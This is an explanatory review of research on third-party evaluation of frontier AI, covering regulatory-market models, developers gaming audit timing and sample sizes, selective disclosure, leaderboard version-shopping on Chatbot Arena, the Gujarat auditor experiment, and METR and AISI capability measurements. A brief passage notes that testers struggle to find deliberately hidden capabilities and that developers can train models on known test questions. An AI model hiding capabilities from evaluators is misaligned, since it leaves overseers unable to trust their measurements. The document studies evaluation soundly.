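This reasoning assumes that everyone looks ahead. Bova and colleagues also simulate a market of 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy others who earn more, and very occasionally try something new. The simulation gives the share of time the market spends in each combination of behaviours.

The results matter most in the "dilemma zone", where companies would skip safety work without a regulator, even though they would do better as a group if all were safe. When skipping safety work makes a company 50% faster, this zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to 78%. At lower risks, the group does better if every company skips safety work, and at higher risks, companies choose safety without a regulator.

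With bounties, practically no regulator invests, and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe, as they would with no regulators. With vigilant incentives, high-quality regulators become common and unsafe behaviour falls but doesn't disappear. After a long period of good behaviour, some companies get into the habit of working safely whatever their regulator does. Being a low-quality regulator then becomes more profitable than being a high-quality one (1.2 against 0.2 in the table), so regulators stop investing and unsafe companies eventually return.

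Bova and colleagues warn that bounties can also arise by accident. If evaluators win trust and future work mainly by exposing unsafe developers, the reputation they gain works like a bounty. This could affect nonprofit evaluators, which may get more attention for an alarming result than for a year in which developers behaved well because they expected scrutiny.

The published version, *Both eyes open* (2024), discusses the bug bounties that many technology companies offer for reports of security flaws. These work well because the company offers the reward itself and suffers little when someone claims it. If a regulator started punishing companies based on those reports, the bounties could fail in the way the model predicts.

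The same version tests a mixture of the two incentives. The market for good auditing collapses when 20% of the money goes to bounties, but survives in a slightly weaker form at 10%. Simple arithmetic may explain most of this result, which would make it weaker evidence against bounties than it seems. With a total payment of 1.2, an 80% share leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, which doesn't cover the extra cost of 1, while a 90% share leaves 1.08, which does. A government with a larger budget could probably afford some bounties.

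### The risk of overregulation

Good regulators can also do harm in the model, by slowing companies down where the risk is low and speed is valuable. When regulators' detection rate is about 60%, companies become safe roughly when the group would want them to. At much higher rates, companies become safe even where everyone would gain more from speed. Average welfare jumps once the payment exceeds 1, but very large payments reduce it, because regulators then keep investing and punishing companies even where this deters no one.

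As an illustration, Bova and colleagues suppose that the disaster risk from large language models is around 50% and that skipping safety work makes development about four times as fast. At that speed, the dilemma zone begins only at a risk of 75%, so a regulatory market would mostly do harm.

In the basic model, overregulation is a concern even at a 50% chance of disaster, because a disaster harms only the company that causes it and welfare is the sum of the companies' payoffs. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefits of having the technology sooner, regulatory markets do much better, and with large enough harms overregulation stops being an important concern. This version is more relevant to AI systems that could injure people who never bought them.

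Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government that regulates companies directly and always invests in high-quality tests. The government removes all unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone, but overregulates far more than the market does outside that zone. Private regulators give up where they can't deter anyone, which Bova and colleagues consider an advantage of the market.

That advantage could become a weakness if AI capabilities outgrow the tests, because private regulators leave when testing becomes too hard as well as when it is unnecessary. Suppose new capabilities reduce a high-quality regulator's detection rate from 60% to 30%, and companies respond by cutting corners. The regulator would keep its vigilant payment only 9% of the time and would do better to stop investing.

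Vigilant incentives also require the government to find out when a regulator has missed something, which may not happen in AI evaluation. The basic model assumes that the government always finds out. If it discovered only half of the misses, the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1, and if it discovered a tenth, the payment would have to exceed 10. Dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet misused would leave few traces. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need its own expert monitoring of the most advanced systems, so private evaluators can't fully replace public ones.

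Vigilant incentives also require a reasonably large number of companies, but only a handful of developers train frontier models. With 10 companies instead of 50, companies behave more erratically and the incentives reduce risk less. The number of auditors makes no difference in the simulation, but the model leaves out competition between auditors for clients. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors that seem likely to judge them favourably.

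Governments could instead fine auditors when an AI system they passed causes a disaster. In the simulation, a large enough fine eliminates low-quality auditing except where the risk is very low. But Bova and colleagues think good auditors would leave the market if they also expected to be fined because even their tests miss a lot.

### When developers work on what the test measures

So far, we have treated developers as either safe or unsafe. A real developer has many possible faults to fix and limited time, so it can respond to a test by fixing only what the test measures.

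*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in audits that must protect people's privacy. An auditor publishes statistics on several kinds of harm, such as how often a screening system wrongly rejects people from different groups. The auditor adds random noise to the statistics so that readers can't learn much about any individual. The total loss of privacy has a fixed limit, so making one statistic more precise means making others less precise. The auditor must also divide its capacity for follow-up investigations among the harms. The developer sees both decisions and then reduces the harms the auditor is most likely to notice.

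In the worked example, there are three equally large harms, and the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. If the auditor treats all three alike, the developer reduces each by about 16%. If the auditor instead gives the first harm 60% of its follow-up capacity and 80% of the privacy budget, the developer reduces that harm by 31% and the other two by 5% each. Compared with equal treatment, this lowers harm weighted by importance by about 5% but raises the unweighted total by about 3%.

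Burnat and Davidson prove that uneven scrutiny can make matters worse. They consider two harms that respond equally to the developer's effort. The auditor sees one less clearly, and that harm has at least as much weight as the other in the total harm that escapes scrutiny. If the developer uses its whole effort budget, this weighted total is greater than if it had divided its effort equally between the two.

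This happens because effort has diminishing returns. Suppose one unit of effort on each harm leaves 37% of each, or 74% of one full harm in total. For the same cost, the developer could put 1.2 units into the visible harm and 0.75 into the other, leaving 30% and 47%, or 77% in total. The audit results would improve for the harm it measured well, but total harm would be higher.

An auditor that expects this response can plan for it. Burnat and Davidson wrote an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the auditor's plan after calculating how the developer would react. In simulations, it cut the study's main measure by 5–14% compared with equal treatment when all harms mattered equally. When some harms mattered more, it cut the measure by 20–44% compared with equal treatment and did 13–20% better than a plan that allocated scrutiny only by importance. At the tightest privacy limit, the plans performed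 about the same.

These percentages overstate the practical benefit because the measure weights harm by how poorly the auditor can observe it. The measure can therefore improve when the auditor observes more, even if harm doesn't fall. In the worked example, the measure fell by 17%, but weighted harm itself fell by only 5%. No one has shown that real developers respond to an audit plan in this way.

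### When developers know when the test is coming

Burnat and Davidson (2026) examine timing in a second paper, *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. European law requires large online platforms to report regularly on how they moderate content, and providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor those systems after release. Burnat and Davidson simulate a company that files 12 reports, one every six months, about a single measure such as an error rate or a score. The auditor checks some of the reports and flags any that differ from the truth by more than sampling error would explain.

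They test five ways of misreporting against five audit policies. The table gives the average number of reports that pass before the auditor first detects a problem, for three of the ways:

| Audit policy | Adds 5 points to every report | Adds 5 points only when no audit is due | Adds 5 points and reports on fewer cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never detected | Never detected |
| Every third report | 2.0 | Never detected | Never detected |
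| Four random dates, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never detected | Never detected |
| Every third report, with a minimum sample size | 2.0 | Never detected | 2.0 |
| Every fourth report, then all reports after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never detected | Never detected |

A company that knows the audit dates can be honest on those dates and exaggerate the rest of the time. Choosing the dates at random doesn't help if the auditor announces them. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random dates secret, the auditor needed 1.3 reports on average to catch a company that always exaggerated, and 2.1 to catch one that tried to guess the dates. It caught both in all 30 simulated runs.

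Companies can exaggerate more when they report on fewer cases, because the auditor's rule allows larger errors in smaller samples. With 1,000 cases, a report can differ from the truth by about 3 points before the rule flags it, but with 100 cases it can differ by almost 10. A 5-point exaggeration would therefore be flagged in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. Requiring a minimum sample size solves this, though it also flags honest companies that have few cases. More frequent audits don't solve it.

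The other two ways are to report figures that are a year out of date, or to calculate the measure in five defensible ways and report the best result. When the auditor checked every third report, it took an average of 6.4 reports to detect the outdated figures and 2.7 to detect the selective reporting. After a standard correction to keep the auditor from falsely accusing honest companies over repeated audits, the averages rose to 9.0 and 4.2.

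The benchmark shows which combinations of audit and misreporting are possible, but not which are likely. Its companies follow fixed scripts and have no profits or penalties, so it can't show that a real company would choose to misreport. Its auditor also learns the exact truth whenever it checks, which no evaluator of a frontier model can do. Testers have struggled to find deliberately hidden capabilities.

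An evaluator should make its skill and its rate of inspection public, but keep the dates and the questions secret. The inspection game seems to support announcing inspections, while the benchmark shows the damage an announcement can do, but the two concern different information. A developer that knows an evaluator is skilled and will inspect 40% of the time has a reason to comply throughout, whereas one that knows the dates has a reason to comply only on those dates. A developer that knows the exact questions can also train its model to answer them.

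AI evaluators often can't run surprise tests, because their contracts let the developer influence the timing and scope of their work. If an evaluator needs permission for each test, the developer knows about the test in advance.

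## Which developers submit to evaluation, and which evaluators do they choose?

A developer that controls access to its model knows when the model will be tested, and can also decide whether outsiders test it at all, who does so, and which results reach the public. Even accurate tests will mislead customers if only unusual developers take them, or if developers publish only their luckiest results.

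### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that if sellers know how good their products are and can prove it, nearly all of them can be expected to reveal their quality voluntarily. Economists call this argument unravelling.

Suppose an AI system's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and customers pay $1 for each point they expect. Each developer knows its score and can prove it for free. If every developer stayed silent, customers would pay $50, so developers with scores above 50 would publish. Customers would then expect a silent developer to score between 0 and 50 and would pay it $25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until every developer with a score above 0 publishes. As in Akerlof's car market, the best sellers leave first, but here they leave the silent group rather than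 the market, and customers end up fully informed.

If voluntary disclosure worked for AI, nobody would need to make evaluation compulsory. But testing costs money. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, customers pay a developer its expected score in dollars, and it costs $10 to have a system evaluated and publish the result. If every developer scoring below t stays silent, customers pay each of them t/2. A developer scoring t gains by publishing only if t − 10 is more than t/2, so developers with scores below 20 stay silent. If the cost were $50, nobody would publish.

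The argument also depends on customers understanding published results and drawing the right conclusion when a developer publishes none. Suppose that only 40% of customers do this, and that the rest pay $50 for any system. Publishing can then raise the price only for that 40%, so if it costs $10, developers with scores below 50 stay silent. If only 20% of customers understand, no developer publishes at the same cost.

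Silence can also have innocent causes. Suppose that publishing is free but a quarter of developers, good and bad alike, are unable to do it. Developers with scores below about 33 can then stay silent too, because customers can't tell them apart from those unable to publish, and customers pay $33 for any silent system. Half of all developers stay silent, and half of those are unable to publish.

AI developers can offer several excuses for avoiding outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues note that companies withhold some details of chemical, biological and nuclear threats because publishing them could help an attacker, and that they may use some dangerous systems only internally. A developer may also fail to find an evaluator. By the paper's estimate, only a few hundred people work full time on the safety evaluation of frontier AI at specialist nonprofits and government institutes, which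 would be too few if every developer wanted the highest level of assurance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have outside evaluations unless they can't find a qualified evaluator.

Developers sometimes use an evaluator without naming it, so outsiders can't always tell who tested a system. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI took part less consistently. They also knew of no Chinese system that a third party had tested before release. The developers that volunteer may be larger, closer to the evaluators' offices or keener to sell to governments, so this pattern doesn't show that their systems are safer.

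### When care costs more than it earns

Brundage and colleagues fear adverse selection among AI developers, in which careless companies undercut careful ones, and voluntary audits could make it worse. An audit adds to a careful developer's costs, so if only some companies take part, the responsible ones may become less competitive while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. But Brundage and colleagues also expect developers that pass demanding audits to win customers, especially governments and regulated industries. Which effect is stronger depends on how many customers can tell a demanding audit from an empty claim.

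In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) model what happens when few users can understand a certificate of an AI system's reliability. A credence good is something whose quality the buyer can't easily judge even after using it, such as legal advice. In their model, two providers each choose between a fast, cheap AI system and a more reliable one. The provider of a reliable system can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it. The others won't pay extra for reliability, though they benefit from it if they happen to choose that system.

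Suppose a reliable system saves each user $12 in errors, costs $3 more per user to run, and is slower, which users count as a $1 loss. Developing it costs $2.50 for each user in the market. Users also have fairly strong habits, worth up to $10 in the model, that tie them to one of the two providers. For simplicity, the certificate is free and the share of users who understand it is fixed, although in the full model a provider can spend money to raise that share.

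| Share of users who understand the certificate | Extra profit from being the only reliable provider, per user in the market, before the development cost |
|---|---|
| 25% | −$0.33 |
| 50% | $0.69 |
| 75% | $1.81 |
| 90% | $2.52 |
| 100% | $3.02 |

About 90% of users have to understand the certificate before either provider will spend the $2.50. The share is this high partly because the unreliable provider cuts its price to keep its customers. If only half understand it, the result is what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap. Both providers offer the unreliable system, although a single reliable provider would leave society about $1.76 per user better off after all costs.

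Better certificates are one remedy, since more users understand a simple grade than a long technical report. Legal liability is another, and it works even if no users understand the certificate. In the example, when only half of users understand it, making the provider of the unreliable system pay about $4.75 towards each user's errors would be enough to produce a reliable competitor. Banning the unreliable system would gain society $3 per user. But if reliability saved each user $8 instead of $12, the ban would cost society $1 per user, so Zhang and colleagues would reserve minimum standards for uses where mistakes are expensive.

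The numbers in this example are invented, and the paper has no data on how many buyers understand an evaluation report. The share is probably higher among banks than among people using a free chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also stress that theirs is not an unravelling model, because its users draw no conclusions from a missing certificate. A provider without one therefore loses nothing among users who couldn't have read it. They cite a 2003 model by Fishman and Hagerty, in which voluntary disclosure can fail because people don't understand what is disclosed, and mandatory disclosure can then make people better off.

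### Choosing the best report

A developer that agrees to evaluation may still choose its evaluator. Bond issuers have long been able to do this with credit ratings by approaching several agencies and publishing the best rating, a practice economists call ratings shopping.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) argue that although issuers had been paying for credit ratings since the 1970s, ratings shopping inflated ratings before the 2008 crisis because assets had become more complex. Honest agencies give a simple asset nearly the same rating, so an issuer gains little by asking a second agency. When an asset is hard to value, honest ratings differ more, and the issuer gains more by choosing the highest.

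Suppose an AI system's true score is 50, and two honest evaluators each independently report either 40 or 60, with equal chance. The developer publishes only the higher score. That score is 40 a quarter of the time, when both evaluators report 40, and 60 otherwise, so the average published score is 55. If the errors double from 10 points to 20, the average rises to 60.

| Reports the developer can choose from | Average published score with errors of 10 | Average published score with errors of 20 |
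|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 65 |
| 5 | 59.4 | 68.8 |

Nobody lies in this example, so making evaluators more honest wouldn't help. A customer could correct the score by subtracting 5 points, but only if they knew how many reports the developer had ordered and how large the errors were. If the errors doubled and the customer still subtracted 5, they would overrate the system by 5 points.

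AI systems become harder to measure as they improve, because evaluators can differ more in the tools, time and instructions they give a system. Developers then gain more from shopping for a favorable evaluator, just as customers have more need of a reliable score. For dangerous capabilities, a developer would want the lowest score, and an evaluator that is poor at eliciting those capabilities will report a low score in good faith.

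### Choosing the best version

Even when there is only one evaluator, a developer can send it many versions of a system and publish the best result. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking that developers and journalists follow closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several datasets from the site, covering 2 million of these contests and 243 models.

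"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10. Meta's total rises to 43 if the site's separate ranking for models that handle images is included. Academic laboratories tested none. Developers could see how each version scored and didn't have to publish the scores they disliked.

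To measure how much this helped, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, which employs several of them and competes on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so the result was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that chooses its best score is exploiting noise. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, publishing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 about 20.

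Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. The two figures are compatible, since 11 points is roughly what 50 identical copies would produce if more votes had halved the margin of error. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but the simulation is weaker evidence than the test with identical copies. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another. Arena also objected that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed versions differ, which they chose arbitrarily.

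Real versions aren't identical, and the two sides disagree about what the ranking is for. Arena thinks it is good that developers can find the version people like best. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will find the version that suits Arena's voters but is no better elsewhere. When they trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on a test designed to resemble Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, scores that test. But the Llama 4 release gave the worry some support, because Meta had entered a version customised to please human judges. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

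Arena and Singh et al. also disagree about whether the rules favoured large companies. Arena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, that this policy had been public since March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh et al. say that Cohere had never tested privately before their study, and that they learned of the practice only when they asked why one of Cohere's models was getting so few votes.

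Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it began marking a model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated April, Arena also promises a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

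New votes should remove most of the luck from a published score, but they don't show how many versions a developer tried. The 2026 policy still lets developers test several versions privately, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be permanent and public, and for a limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

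The best evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

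Plants had been paying about $480 for an audit, although doing one properly cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. This suggests some auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported. Independent engineers who measured the same plants soon afterwards found 59% over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the auditors had reported only 7% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

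The experiment covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010, and the researchers chose about half at random for the new system. They made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

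False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Better auditors choosing to join the new system can't explain the drop, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

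About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's practice of punishing large violations most severely. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants, so plants had reason to fear an honest report.

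The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A reputation for leniency would still be valuable if plants chose their auditors, even with repeat measurements, and a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if nobody repeated the measurements. The researchers also found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from the random assignment.

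### With few evaluators and few developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, which made it possible to assign them at random. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, for example, and SecureBio on biological risks, so random assignment would often select one without the right expertise. Where only one organisation can test for a particular risk, a developer can't choose a more lenient evaluator, but nobody else can replace that organisation or check its work.

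The small number of frontier developers can also threaten evaluators' independence. Brundage and colleagues report that in other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of its income. An evaluator that worked only for five frontier developers would get at least 20% of its income from its largest client. They suggest that AI might need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could also take other kinds of work.

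Paying from a central fund would remove this dependence on fees, and it doesn't require many evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of money, including insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers and an industry levy. They like the idea of insurers, who lose money if an assessment is wrong, but recommend no single scheme because there is little evidence on any of them. How the fund pays also matters, as the models of bounties and vigilant incentives showed. In Gujarat, the plants also had to admit the auditor assigned to them. An AI developer that can refuse access next time keeps much of its influence over the evaluator even if someone else pays.

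Repeat measurements may be the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. A public institute could redo a random share of private evaluators' tests. The UK's AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, is larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. But the engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment as the auditors, so a large difference usually meant that the auditor was wrong. If a private evaluator gets a model to complete a dangerous task and the institute's repeat test doesn't, the private evaluator is probably right, because the model did complete the task. Paying evaluators to match the repeat test would punish the more skilful one. An accuracy bonus should therefore be smaller when an evaluator misses capabilities that the repeat test finds, but not when it finds more.

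## How does a capability jump widen what evaluators do not know?

Even an honest evaluator with full access will miss a capability if none of its tests is hard enough to reveal it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how large this error is likely to be. The same three researchers also modelled the market for private regulators, but this paper leaves out incentives and treats testing as a measurement problem.

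### When a system outgrows the best tests

In the model, dangerous capabilities lie on a single scale, and a system can do everything up to its true level Y. The evaluator reports the highest level at which it saw the system succeed. A test may miss a capability but never gives a false alarm, so the report can't be higher than Y.

The tests can be better at some levels than at others. Write r(u) for their sensitivity at level u, meaning the rate at which they detect capabilities there. The probability that the evaluator reports level y or lower is

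F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y.

The integral adds up the sensitivity of the tests between y and the true level. All of those tests have to miss for the reported level to be as low as y.

Suppose the sensitivity is 2 up to level 5, where evaluators have long experience, and 0.2 above it. For a system at level 5, the average shortfall is ½, so the evaluator reports 4.5 on average. For a system at level 8, the weak tests between 5 and 8 all miss with probability exp(−0.2 × 3), or 55%. The average shortfall is then

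(1 − e^−0.6)/0.2 + e^−0.6 × ½ ≈ 2.26 + 0.27 = 2.53.

The first term is the shortfall within the three weakly tested levels, and the second is the amount added when all the weak tests miss.

| True level of the system | Average level reported | Average shortfall | Chance that the tests find nothing above level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 6 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 82% |
| 7 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 67% |
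| 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 55% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 37% |

A system at level 8 is three levels more dangerous than one at level 5, but the average report rises by only one level. The reports also vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 0.5. A fixed safety margin doesn't solve this, because the right margin depends on the true level, which the evaluator doesn't know. A report of 4.5 is only 1.8 times as likely to come from a system at level 5 as from one at level 8.

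Regulators who act when a system crosses a threshold will also act late. They have an even chance of noticing the crossing once the system is about 0.35 levels past a threshold at level 4, or about 3.5 levels past a threshold at level 7.

Bova and colleagues say this distribution will usually be hard to estimate accurately. A single scale is also a simplification, since a system may be expert at hacking and poor at biology. But the model explains how a jump can make evaluators' reports less informative even if the evaluators are as skilled as before.

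### How METR measures a time horizon

METR compares AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same task six times. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

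METR then fits a curve to each system's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects its ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the right side equals zero, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 8 and β = 1, for example, the horizon is 256 minutes, and the system has a 27% chance on a task twice as long.

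The time horizon measures how difficult a task the system can do, not how long the system works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for an experienced one.

Early in 2026, METR's hardest tasks were becoming too easy for the best systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. A month later, the interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR,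 wrote that she didn't take the specific number literally.

In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 test tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

| System | Tasks in the suite | Estimated horizon (hours) | Interval (hours) | Top of the interval divided by the bottom |
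|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 228 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 228 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4.8 | 1.8–21 | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | About 12 | 5.3–66 | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 228 | At least 16 | 8.5–55 | 6.5 |

(The first four rows are January figures, and METR corrected an error in its method in March.)

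Five tasks are too few to estimate a horizon precisely. A system with a 50% chance of solving each one would solve at least four, or at most one, 38% of the time. Repeating each task helps little, because a system that solves a task once usually solves it every time.

This resembles the example with weak tests above level 5, except that METR fits a curve to all the results instead of reporting the hardest task completed. Its estimate for a very capable system therefore mostly becomes less precise, and isn't necessarily too low. The intervals around these estimates also overstate the uncertainty about which of two systems is better, since both attempt the same tasks.

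### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times behind these figures are mostly estimates.

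The open-ended tasks test judgment, which matters for automating AI research but is hard for a program to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on these tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", but its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

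METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects such trends to stay hard to establish.

OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite. Faisal also describes calculations by the author and investor Ramez Naam, based on data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Naam estimates that the horizon on real work at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly 5 and 11 hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

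These numbers are second-hand and depend on Naam's adjustments, but a gap of that size would be several times wider than the interval for Mythos Preview. METR's intervals mainly cover chance variation in which similar tasks it chose, not the larger question of how well a customer's work resembles those tasks.

### How reliable is the trend?

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical critique from October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results on the older suite, covering 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, and their method predicted success on tasks held back from the analysis better than METR's did.

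They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a small improvement can extend a system's time horizon across most of that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This changes the estimates mainly for systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the methods give nearly the same estimates. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the results almost matched METR's horizons.

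They also warn that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising evenly with human time once tasks take a human more than about 30 hours, where the old tasks ended. If there is another flat stretch between, say, 40 and 400 hours, a modest improvement would look like a tenfold jump. A steep stretch would make a large improvement look small.

They also found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Repeated runs therefore add less information than the same number of independent runs would.

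*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how errors in the human task times affect the results. Allowing for these errors changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more reliable because an error that doubles every task's length also doubles every horizon, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. Regulators' thresholds, however, usually concern what a system can do now, so the horizon matters more to them than the doubling time, even though it is less reliable.

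### A second jump, in hacking

AISI uses simulated computer networks to measure a more specific capability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to compromise AISI's small, weakly defended test network. By December, the two Astra models were reliably compromising Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

Nobody was actively defending Zero Energy, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results may therefore overstate how easily the models could compromise a real company, but they leave little doubt that the models can compromise a network like this one under these conditions.

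Once two models succeed every time on the same network, AISI can't use that network to tell which is better or how much harder a network each could compromise. It has learned a lot about one capability, but needs a harder network to find where that capability ends.

### Did the systems jump, or only the scores?

In network attacks, steady progress could produce a sudden change in a score. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 4% of attacks. At 95% it completes 21%, at 99% it completes 74%, and at 99.9% it completes 97%. Real attackers can retry some steps, so the true pattern is less extreme, but gradual improvement could still take a model from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding.

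METR's measurements also fit steady progress fairly well. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about 8.6 hours, which is well within the interval for Opus 4.6, so the apparent leap may have been partly luck.

The November growth rate, a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), isn't new either. It falls between the doubling times METR had already found in January, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* likewise found somewhat faster progress than in earlier years but no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded one kind of training.

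The choice of tasks explains some of the apparent acceleration. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

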